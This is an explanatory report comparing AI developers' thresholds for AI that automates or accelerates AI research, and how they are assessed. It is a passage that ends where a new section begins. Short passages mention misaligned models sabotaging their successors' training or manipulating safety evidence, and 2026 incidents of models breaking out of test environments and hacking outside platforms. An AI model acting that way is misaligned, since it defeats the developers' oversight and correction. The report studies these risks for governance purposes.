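# How AI developers judge whether their models have crossed thresholds for automating AI research

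## Why developers set a threshold for AI that does AI research

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of making better AI models: finding ideas, writing code, training models, running experiments and studying the results. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies that build the most capable models, now use their models to do part of this work. In published policies, both companies and Google DeepMind name a level at which AI automates or sharply speeds up AI research, and link that level to stronger safeguards. Judging whether a model or a company has reached that level has proved hard.

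By early December 2026, Anthropic had told prospective investors that it met its own threshold because of the progress it expected, though it judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, fell short, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). It had also put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and wanted other developers to slow down too, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026).

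### A week of AI research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a public account of how the company's researchers use AI, divides their work into the research group Epoch AI's six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate.

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn mathematics faster if it trained on easy problems before hard ones. On Monday she picks this idea over two others and plans a trial with two small models that differ only in the order of the problems. On Tuesday she writes the code that sorts the problems, and on Wednesday she launches both training runs. One crashes overnight. She spends Thursday tracing the crash to a badly formatted file, then restarts the run. On Friday she sees a small gain that might be noise and tells her group, which must decide whether the idea deserves a larger trial.

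AI agents, meaning models that act on a computer over many steps, can already do a good part of some of a researcher's tasks. OpenAI reports that agents write code for its researchers, monitor their runs and troubleshoot its systems, and that one team has stopped holding help sessions for stuck colleagues. But high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents produced, and people still chose which ideas to pursue. The steps of research also depend on one another, so an agent that writes perfect code in a minute does little for a researcher who is waiting for chips. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hard to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort.

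### The feedback loop and the harms it could bring

Once a model can do some AI research, its developers can use it to build the next model. If that model is better at research, its own successor may arrive even sooner. This is usually called recursive self-improvement, though definitions vary. Fortune (2026) describes models that design and build the next generation with little human intervention, while The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* uses the term for a system that makes its successor with no human help. The loop can start well before AI works alone, when AI tools help researchers get more done.

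Researchers disagree about how far the acceleration would go. In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and their risks, point to economic models in which many years of progress at the current rate happen in months. OpenAI thinks that agents are meaningfully accelerating its research, but doubts that overall progress will increase as fast as the amount of code and number of experiments, because limited computing power and other bottlenecks hold it back.

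The most obvious harm is that safeguards fall behind. Testing a model for dangerous abilities, building filters against misuse and securing a company's computers all take time. If two years of AI progress happen in one, the people doing this work have half as long for each step. Anthropic warns in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that faster AI research could by itself make every other threat in the policy, including chemical and biological weapons, develop very quickly.

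OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can also do safety research. How much harm automation does then depends on whether safety work speeds up as much as everything else, which OpenAI concedes it cannot assume. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, concluded in September that developers should slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for pacing the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention has time to keep up. Two months later he proposed a law under which a developer could not use a much more capable new model to advance its next frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days, except for safety work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Gangwar reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own.

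Theft is also more serious when a model can do AI research. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. A thief can then use it to develop better models. Anthropic therefore recommends that any developer at this level be able to show that theft would not significantly help even a team backed by a leading state to cause a catastrophe. It wants the same assurance about insiders, including the company's chief executive.

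A model might also work against its developers by pursuing goals they did not intend, which researchers call misalignment. A misaligned model inside an AI company would be unusually well placed to do this. Anthropic warns that it could manipulate how its successors are trained and the evidence people use to judge their safety. Gangwar recalls the 2026 incidents in which models broke out of their test environments and hacked outside platforms. Those incidents did not involve shaping a successor, but they make it harder to assume that agents will stay within the limits people set for them.

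A company or state whose AI speeds up its own research may also gain a growing lead over rivals whose AI does not yet do so. Anthropic counts AI among the fields where fast progress could rapidly disrupt the global balance of power.

Rapid AI progress can cause safeguards to fall behind and power to shift suddenly. Theft and tampering depend more on what a model can do and how much a company relies on it, so they could happen even if the company's progress had not sped up. A threshold meant to warn of all four harms has to cover the speed of progress as well as the model's capabilities and the company's reliance on it.

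### Frameworks, and who makes the finding

A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking levels of AI capability to safeguards. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. A capability threshold is a level of ability or effect at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. Setting the threshold in advance lets a company decide how to respond before it has a valuable new model and a strong incentive to continue.

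Anthropic's framework is voluntary, and the company has rewritten it more than once. An earlier version required Anthropic to stop training a model that reached a specified threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. Semafor reported that the company dropped that pledge in February 2026, and one executive said unilateral commitments made little sense with competitors "blazing ahead". Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and does not commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. Its own plans for the AI research threshold include keeping logs of all critical development work and using AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by human or AI insiders. OpenAI has the same difficulty with acting alone. In *People must remain in control of the future*, it complains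 of having to make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories work to comparable standards, and it proposes shared capability thresholds.

Findings appear in two kinds of document. A system card accompanies a new model and gives its test results and safety findings. A Risk Report, which Anthropic has required of itself since February 2026, appears every three to six months and covers all of the company's public models, along with internal ones that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Internal models matter here because a company can use a model to work on its successor long before releasing it. According to The Indian Express's account of METR's investigation at Anthropic, unreleased models caused the acceleration that METR found.

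At Anthropic, in-house specialists draft the Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the final decision. They report it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects part of the board. They need the approval of both only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risks that other developers' models already pose. Outside reviewers may comment, and the policy requires them to for some reports, but the company still makes the decision.

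### Ruled out, not ruled out, crossed

Ruling out a threshold means concluding, with stated confidence, that a model or company has not crossed it. Assessors may also conclude that the threshold has been crossed, or that the evidence does not allow anyone to rule out a crossing. This last conclusion means that they do not know whether the threshold has been crossed, but readers easily mistake it for an admission that it has.

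Anthropic was close to that middle position in February 2026, when it determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI research threshold then in force. But Anthropic (2026) wrote that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". So it also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, similar to the one it would have had to produce if the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI took a similar approach to cyberattack risk. In August, it confined work on its model Astra to more secure research environments because preliminary evidence suggested the model might have critical cyberattack abilities.

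Whether a company should act depends on the data and on how certain it must be that a model has crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but still thought it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold. A company that must act whenever a crossing is plausible would have had to act on that assessment, even though a company that waits for a finding that the threshold has been crossed would not.

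### Ability and pace

A threshold for AI research can test whether a model could do the work of a company's researchers if given the chance. It can also test whether, over many months, the company's newest models are improving much faster than earlier ones did, and whether AI is the reason. Anthropic's threshold has one branch for ability and one for the pace of improvement.

A model's ability to do research and the pace of research do not always rise together. A model that could replace the entire research staff would not change the pace if the company did not use it, while one that could replace nobody might raise the pace a good deal if every researcher used it all day. Pace can also rise because a company has bought more chips or hired more people, so a fast year by itself proves little about AI. Pace is different from productivity too, and Anthropic clarified its wording in April 2026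 because readers could have taken a doubling to mean either one. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that writing eight times as much code does not mean doing eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. The distinction between ability and pace explains how Anthropic could judge, on consecutive days in November, that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold and that the company did.

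It also makes this threshold odd to test. Faster AI research appears first inside the company that is testing for it. With biological weapons, by contrast, a developer can check whether its model helps a student with a dangerous procedure, outside experts can repeat the check, and any harm would occur outside the company. Nobody can repeat Anthropic's 2026 without AI tools to see how much progress the company would have made.

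Outsiders lack the internal figures on staff, computing power and unreleased models that they would need for a good estimate, and the company has a commercial reason not to share them. METR had inside access for an eleven-week investigation, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the main conclusions without most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic redacted that evidence as information that could speed up other developers. Insiders may not notice an acceleration in time either. Zinner reports that Anthropic has told investors it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened.

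AI systems also help with the measuring. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge how often its agents succeeded at their tasks. Anthropic expects that AI systems at the threshold might do much of the research and analysis behind a risk assessment. It wants reviewers to account for the possibility that those systems have manipulated the evidence.

### Kinds of evidence, and the effort behind a score

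Several kinds of evidence bear on the question. Economic theory relates faster research work to faster progress. Testers give models research tasks and score the results. Researchers estimate how much AI helps them, and controlled experiments check such estimates by comparing work done with and without AI. Companies record what work their staff hand over to AI agents and how it turns out. Trends in benchmark scores indicate whether models are improving faster than before, and outside reviewers examine the developer's case as a whole. The research tasks mostly measure what models can do, while benchmark trends mostly measure the pace of progress. The other kinds of evidence fall somewhere in between.

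A model's test score depends on elicitation, which means the prompts, tools, computing budget and repeated attempts that testers use to bring out its best performance. A model asked to write a faster training program may fail if it gets one attempt and can't run its code, but succeed if it can run the code, reason in steps and try ten times. If each of those ten attempts has an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

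A low score therefore helps rule out a threshold only if the testers put in about as much effort as the company's own researchers would. In October 2024, reviewing the first year of its policy, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had not taken the best of several attempts or prompted the model to reason step by step. It considered the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models low, and lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six so that its teams would not have to rush. However, more attempts do not always mean more ability. Ten attempts are much more useful when a researcher can measure each result, such as a program's running time, than when she has to read all ten to find the right one.

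## What each developer's threshold says

Whether a company has crossed its threshold depends a lot on how the threshold is worded. Anthropic first set a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and has reworded it four times since, most recently in July 2026. OpenAI still appears to use the levels it set in April 2025. Anthropic put its threshold at twice the normal rate of progress, while OpenAI put its upper level at five times the 2024 rate.

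### Anthropic's thresholds before 2026

Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, matched levels of ability with sets of safeguards, which the company called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the research group GovAI. The policy had no threshold for AI research. The closest was one for autonomous replication and adaptation, a model's ability to copy itself to other computers and keep running without human help. Anthropic tested for this kind of autonomy with software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours.

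In October 2024 Anthropic decided that such abilities would not yet call for stronger safeguards, so it turned the threshold into a checkpoint. If a model reached it, Anthropic would run more tests and speed up its preparation of stronger safeguards. In the same revision, Anthropic added the first threshold for AI research, which covered systems that could significantly advance AI development. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it did so because such systems could bring advances too fast for the company to evaluate and might be an early sign that AI could automate research in other fields.

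In the 2024 revision, Anthropic also stopped prescribing specific tests, which could miss new risks or raise the alarm too early. It instead required an affirmative case that each model was sufficiently far from the thresholds. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic could deploy a model that was far enough from the threshold, or one that had crossed it if the stricter safeguards were already in place. In effect, the company needed the stricter safeguards whenever it could not show that a model was far from the threshold.

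In March 2025, Anthropic split its AI research threshold into two levels. AI R&D-4 was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work. AI R&D-5 was the ability to dramatically accelerate effective scaling, which is the growth in computing power when better algorithms count as extra computing power. A model could plausibly reach AI R&D-4 long before AI R&D-5. Even if it could do everything a new recruit does, including writing data-sorting code and restarting crashed training runs, progress might hardly speed up because senior researchers might still have to wait for chips and choose between ideas.

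At AI R&D-4, Anthropic worried more about sabotage than theft because, as it explained in May 2025, a model at this level could work against the company from inside without anyone stealing its weights. If a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic therefore had to write an affirmative case that identified the most immediate misalignment risks and explained how it had reduced them. In February 2026, the company found this threshold very hard to rule out for Claude Opus 4.6.

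### The 2026 rewrite and its revisions

Two weeks after its finding on Opus 4.6, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped both levels. In the new version, Anthropic would consider the threshold crossed if a model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Automating entry-level work was no longer enough. Anthropic moved its concern about sabotage to a separate threshold, for AI systems that a company relies on heavily and gives wide access to sensitive assets. A system reaches that threshold once it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely, even if it has not automated or sped up any research.

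One reason Anthropic gives for the rewrite is that if one developer pauses while others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace. It had also come to think that fixed lists of safeguards for future models were too rigid. It now prefers to specify the argument a developer should be able to make, such as a strong case that no state-backed team could use stolen weights to cause a catastrophe. This leaves room for better safeguards, but Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good argument.

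The April revision is best known for clarifying that a doubling refers to the growth of AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. Anthropic described the revision as mostly clearer wording but acknowledged some changes of substance. Two of those changes matter a great deal to anyone testing the threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) drops the comparison with 2018–2024 and instead compares the company's progress with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. Assessors with good enough data can measure progress between 2018 and 2024, but they can only estimate the rate without AI. The revision also adds that models meet the threshold if they become able to replace Anthropic's whole research staff.

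An awkward consequence of the new comparison was that progress could satisfy this part of the April test without speeding up. Suppose that Anthropic's models used to gain 10 points a year on some index of capabilities, before AI contributed much to the research. Chips then become scarce, and researchers would expect a gain of only 5 points a year without AI. With AI, the models keep gaining 10. That is twice the progress researchers would expect without AI, which is enough to satisfy this part of the test.

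In July, Anthropic decided that such a case should not count. Under version 3.4, progress must be double the expected rate and also double the fastest sustained rate the company has observed without significant help from AI. In the example, the models would have to gain 20 points a year. The new version also requires that a continuing trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration, whereas in April it was enough that the trend "could lead to" it. The company reasons that if AI only cancels out a slowdown from other causes, progress may well continue at the same pace.

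Anthropic says the threshold exists to detect runaway progress, and that is a sensible way to do it. But a company in this position would depend on AI for half its progress, so the risks of theft and tampering would be serious even though its pace had not changed. If chips became plentiful again, its progress could also speed up suddenly. The separate threshold for misaligned systems covers some of this danger, but a company that looks only at the AI research threshold would miss it.

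### Replacing the research staff

The July version keeps both ways of meeting the threshold. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could do the work of all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

This threshold is much harder to reach than AI R&D-4. The models must be able to replace everyone, so a model that did 95% of the work but left people to choose which ideas to pursue would fall short. Anthropic would meet the threshold once its models had this ability, even if it kept all its researchers and didn't use the models.

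The cost condition excludes models that could do the work only at a very high price. If the research staff cost $1 billion a year, models that could do all their work for $4 billion would count, but models that needed $6 billion would not. This limit is generous, since most employers would not replace their staff with something four times as expensive. A generous limit makes sense for a warning, because a company might pay that much for researchers it can copy and run at any hour, and the price may fall.

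A harder problem is that the job changes as AI takes over parts of it. Researchers who hand their coding to agents spend more time planning and checking the agents' work. An assessor who asks in 2027 whether models can replace these researchers is asking about a different job from the one they did in 2023, and one that increasingly consists of tasks the models still do badly. The models could improve a good deal and still seem no closer to fully replacing researchers. Anthropic has not tied this route to the research jobs of any particular year.

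### What doubling means in numbers

Anthropic counts the pace of progress as doubled when one year brings the gains that would normally take two. Its example begins with a year in which computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together, these gains have the same effect as nine times the computing power (3 × 3), which Anthropic calls a 9x effective scaleup.

This growth compounds, so a second normal year would multiply the total by 9 again, and two years of progress come to 9 × 9 = 81. A company that fits both years into one therefore achieves an 81x scaleup. An 18x scaleup corresponds to only about 1.3 years of normal progress, since 9 raised to the power 1.3 is roughly 18. Anyone who simply doubled 9 and set the threshold at 18x would declare it crossed much too early.

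Because scaleups multiply, an 81x scaleup can appear on a chart of capabilities as twice the gain from a 9x scaleup. If every ninefold increase in effective computing power adds 10 points to an index, an 81-fold increase adds 20. The scaleup figures only illustrate the threshold, which concerns capabilities. Anthropic's policy does not name an index, so assessors first have to decide how to measure "aggregate capabilities".

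Suppose, in the same example, that AI cannot make chip factories work faster, so computing power still grows threefold a year. To reach 81x, the company would need a 27-fold gain in algorithms, which would take three years at the normal pace (3 × 3 × 3 = 27). AI would therefore have to triple the pace of algorithmic progress to double the pace of overall progress.

A company could also reach 81x by buying chips. If its computing power grew 27-fold and its algorithms improved threefold as usual, its progress would have doubled without help from AI. Anthropic excludes such cases by requiring that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity.

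### How much proof the wording requires

Anthropic can judge the threshold met if it either observes a doubled rate or expects one. There is good reason to include expectations because, as Zinner points out, by the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind it has already happened. A company that waited for the scores would strengthen its safeguards too late. Anthropic relied on the wording about expectations for its November finding.

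The policy does not specify how soon the expected doubling must arrive or how confident the company must be in its forecast. A company could therefore declare the threshold met years in advance out of caution, or put off declaring it indefinitely by calling its forecasts too uncertain. Outsiders would find either decision hard to challenge. They can check a claim about past progress against published scores, but they need the company's forecasts to check an expectation, and METR was unable to publish the forecasts it saw at Anthropic.

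The standard for causation is low. Anthropic only has to find it plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling. If progress doubled in a year when agents wrote most of the company's code and its chip supply grew as usual, anyone denying a crossing would have to explain why AI was not a plausible cause. A low standard is reasonable for a warning because firm proof would be so hard to get. The standard for predicting future progress is higher, since even greater acceleration has to seem likely, rather than just plausible, if the trend continues.

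The choice of baseline has the opposite effect. To find the fastest earlier rate, Anthropic looks for progress that lasted at least three generations of models, so that a single unusually good model doesn't raise the required rate for all later ones. But a longer run of fast progress does raise the required rate if it counts as having happened without significant help from AI. Suppose models gained 10 points a year until 2024 and 15 points a year over the next three generations. If AI contributed little to the faster run, a doubling now means 30 points a year. If AI contributed significantly, the faster run cannot serve as the baseline, and 20 points a year may be enough.

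The causes of past progress therefore matter as much as the causes of current progress. Zinner reports that Anthropic was fairly confident in August that its speedup in 2025 came from factors other than AI. The more of that speedup the company attributes to other factors, the higher the rate it must reach to cross the threshold. The three-generation rule applies only to the earlier progress. Anthropic sets no minimum period for the new, doubled rate, so it can act without waiting for three more generations of models.

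The burden of proof has shifted since 2025. Anthropic then needed to show that its models were far enough from the threshold. It now considers the threshold met "if we determine" that one of the two conditions holds, so the threshold remains uncrossed if the evidence is too thin to decide. METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the threshold. Anthropic would have struggled to argue under the 2025 rule that they were far enough away, but the present rule doesn't require anything in response to a plausible crossing alone. Anthropic admits in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

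### What follows from a crossing at Anthropic

At this threshold, besides logging its development work, Anthropic plans to do ambitious security research and systematically assess how its Claude models behave. It also plans to become better at finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards, than all outside participants in its bug bounty programmes combined.

Much of Anthropic's plan at the threshold is to continue and report on work that it began before crossing it. It had launched the security projects by April 2026. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed a goal on jailbreaks on 6 October, about a month before it found that it met the threshold. For that goal, it built an automated system and compared the system's results with those of bug bounties on the filters against biological weapons.

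The company's recommendations for the whole industry go further and include security at roughly level 4 of the five levels that the research organisation RAND defined for protecting model weights. The company does not promise to follow these recommendations unilaterally, so crossing the threshold does not oblige it to reach that level.

Crossing a threshold can, however, require Anthropic to get an outside review. It must commission one whenever a Risk Report covers "highly capable" models and its public version leaves out so much that readers could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. Reviewers receive the report, with only legally necessary redactions, within a week of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They assess the reasoning, state any disagreements and judge whether the redactions to the public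 version were reasonable. They cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve them. Since April, the Trust can also ask for a review when no threshold has been crossed.

The duty to get outside review may not apply every time the threshold is crossed. Anthropic calls a model highly capable if it concludes that the model crosses the AI research threshold. But one way to meet the threshold is through the company's rate of progress, which is not a property of any single model. The November finding was based on that rate and not on any existing model, so it is unclear whether a Risk Report covering only existing models would require outside review. Anthropic could settle this by requiring outside review of every report it publishes after a crossing.

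The same definition applies to Anthropic's commitments that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has or is about to have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it requires a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall risk reduction and will delay its own work until it does. If a competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay its work.

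These commitments don't cover what may be the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. In that case Anthropic has no duty to delay, although it says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too. It also expects that it often won't know enough to tell which situation it is in. The original policy was simpler because the duty to pause depended only on Anthropic's own models and safeguards.

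After its November finding, Anthropic went beyond these duties in some ways. Amodei called the delay to the next model's training proactive and said no safety incident had prompted it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He added that the company had used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. The 14-day wait before a new model may help build its successor is also an addition, since the policy sets no fixed waiting period. Anthropic was considering a further revision to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

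### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), AI self-improvement is one of three categories of dangerous ability, alongside cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI had previously treated it as part of a broader category of model autonomy, but separated the two because rapid acceleration in AI capabilities could be hard to track and because self-improvement needs different tests. Each category has a High and a Critical level.

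A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with those researchers' position in 2024. Fixing the year keeps the baseline the same as researchers' jobs change. If OpenAI instead compared each new model with the tools its researchers already had, small improvements could add up to an excellent assistant without any one model appearing to make much difference.

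OpenAI gives no figure for this impact, and a good assistant helps some researchers much more than others. A researcher who spends her days writing code might finish twice as many experiments, while one who is waiting for chips might finish no more than before. Since every researcher has to benefit, assessors need to average such cases somehow, or at least decide how many exceptions to allow. They also have to decide whether a model counts if it could have this impact but few researchers use it.

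Reaching High has limited consequences. OpenAI requires security controls that meet its High standard, and it treats the level as a deadline for investing in the safety research and operations it will need at Critical. It also lists a report on safeguards against misalignment as a potential response for models at High or Critical in any category.

OpenAI defines its Critical threshold as fully automated AI research, and either of two indicators is enough to meet it. The leading indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent, though OpenAI does not define "superhuman" or set a limit on cost. The lagging indicator is a model causing an improvement as large as that from OpenAI's o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies that the same progress took about 20 weeks in 2024.

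The lagging indicator would be clear evidence, but very late. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would have made about three such improvements by the time it could confirm a crossing. Its latest models would then be far more capable than the one that started the acceleration. The leading indicator is supposed to prevent this delay, but whether it does depends largely on how OpenAI would recognise a superhuman research scientist.

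OpenAI starts with automated tests to judge whether a model has reached a level. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score the company has chosen in advance as a sign that a model may have reached that level. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, considers the scores and other evidence, and can request deeper investigation by human experts. If the scores stay below the indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that the model has not reached High or Critical. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendations.

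At Critical, OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. That sounds stricter than anything in Anthropic's present policy, but OpenAI itself decides which safeguards are good enough. The same rule applies to cyberattacks, where it has already led to an important but partial and temporary pause. In August, while its evidence about Astra was still preliminary, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It also held back its largest planned run, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Some Astra training continued under tighter controls. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating and set out stronger safeguards for the model's release.

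A reckless competitor weakens both companies' commitments, but in different ways. OpenAI's safeguards apply whatever others do, except that it may lower them if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. Before doing so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that lower safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's firmest promises to delay apply only when it has a clear lead or its competitors are careful.

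OpenAI said in August that it would extend the framework to cover training as well as deployment. The safeguards it published on 18 November apply to research, internal use and external release. They include training models in environments without internet access and being able to stop the output of research workloads within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The safeguards do not redefine High or Critical self-improvement. OpenAI has also said that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it can be done safely, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

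For thresholds that all developers would share, OpenAI suggests a different kind of test, which combines perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, with other evaluations. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate, and at the first limit the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. Perplexity is easy to measure and does not depend on guesses about how much AI helps researchers. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Those techniques account for much of what agents can do in research, so perplexity alone would be a poor sign of whether AI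 had begun to automate research.

### Google DeepMind and other developers

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has two critical capability levels for machine-learning research. A model reaches the acceleration level if people have used it to speed up AI development, making AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. It reaches the automation level if it can fully automate the work of any team at Google that focuses on improving AI, at roughly comparable total cost.

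Google DeepMind's previous version, from February 2025, covered models that could be used to accelerate progress as well as those that already had been. It also gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example of substantial acceleration. Google DeepMind removed both in September. Its acceleration level now covers only models that have already been used to accelerate progress, and it gives no figure for how much acceleration is enough. Anthropic has kept a figure and can still act on a forecast. When a model reaches a critical level, Google DeepMind reviews the case that the model is safe before releasing it externally. For advanced research abilities, it extended this review to large-scale internal use.

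Some other developers have less detailed thresholds of this kind. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2025) has one for AI that could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of dangerous frontier models. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) includes AI research under advanced autonomy, the ability to complete expert-level tasks without help. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not automated AI research.

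### The thresholds compared

| Threshold | Ability or effect | Baseline | Number | Cost condition | What crossing triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, substitution | Models could replace all research scientists and engineers | Anthropic's own research staff | The entire staff | Within five times the cost | Company safety plans; outside review if the Risk Report is heavily redacted; delay in some competitive situations |
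| Anthropic, acceleration | Observed or expected faster progress, plausibly due to automation | Expected rate and fastest sustained rate, both without significant AI help | 2 times | None | Same as for substitution |
| OpenAI, High | Impact of a mid-career research engineer assistant for every researcher | OpenAI researchers in 2024 | None | None | Security controls at the High standard |
| OpenAI, Critical | Superhuman research-scientist agent, or much faster model improvements for several months | Progress in 2024 (for the faster improvements) | 5 times | None | Halt to development until OpenAI has specified safeguards at the Critical standard |
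| Google DeepMind, acceleration (2025) | AI use has substantially accelerated AI progress | Historical rates | None | None | Safety review before release or large-scale internal use |
| Google DeepMind, automation (2025) | Model can do all the work of any team improving AI | Google's own research teams | Any team | Roughly comparable total cost | Safety review before release or large-scale internal use |

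AI could advance a great deal between the twofold and fivefold thresholds. With a normal scaleup of 9x a year, two years of progress in one comes to 81x, while five years in one comes to 9 × 9 × 9 × 9 × 9, or about 59,000x. This comparison is rough, because OpenAI measures the time between generations of models and uses 2024 as its baseline. A company whose AI tools tripled its rate of progress would be well past Anthropic's threshold and probably past Google DeepMind's acceleration level. Under OpenAI's framework, it would not yet have reached the lagging indicator for Critical, and the rule on halting development would apply only if the company judged that it had a superhuman research scientist.

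## How faster research work becomes faster AI progress

A company can time its researchers as they write a program with and without AI. Thresholds on the pace of progress concern how quickly generations of models improve, which is much harder to measure. Faster work leads to faster progress through several steps. Finishing a task sooner raises a researcher's output, which adds to her team's. The team's work yields better algorithms, which combine with growing computing power to produce more capable models. Part of the gain can be lost at each step, and much of the theory is an attempt to work out how much.

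### From a faster task to a more productive researcher

Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up, and the same arithmetic applies to a researcher's work. Suppose she spends half her time coding, and AI makes only the coding 10 times as fast. Ten hours of work shrink to five hours of other tasks and half an hour of coding, so she is about 1.8 times as fast overall (10 ÷ 5.5). In general, if coding takes up a share p of her time and becomes s times as fast, the whole job becomes 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s) times as fast.

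Even instant coding would only make her twice as fast. If AI also halved the time she needs for everything else, the ten hours would shrink to three.

Amdahl's law holds when people do the same mix of work as before, but researchers tend to write more code when it takes less effort. Kwa points out that if research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and coding was half the job, code output could at most double, but Anthropic's rose eightfold. He therefore uses formulas in which one kind of work can partly replace the other. Under the simplest of these, researchers become about 2.8 times as productive (the square root of 8) if coding was half the job and AI helped with nothing else.

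That result barely depends on how well code can substitute for other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers must have cut coding to about 17% of their time while producing 23 times as much code per hour, and they are 2.75 times as productive overall. If it is a very good substitute, they must be spending 95% of their time coding at 4.2 times the old speed, and they are about 3.1 times as productive.

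A shakier assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. AI may use more lines for the same job, and researchers now build tools they would never have bothered to write by hand. If AI-assisted code were 1.83 times as long, a rough figure Kwa takes from an earlier METR experiment, real code output would have grown about 4.4 times. If AI also sped up unimportant code the most, researchers would be 1.8 to 2.1 times as productive. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5 times, though some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusions.

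It is also hard to estimate productivity gains from tests of what AI can do alone. One common measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation, according to a January note by METR (2026). A model that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take people longer to sort out. To calculate the productivity gain, researchers would have to record how long people spend prompting the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code themselves.

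### From productive researchers to better algorithms

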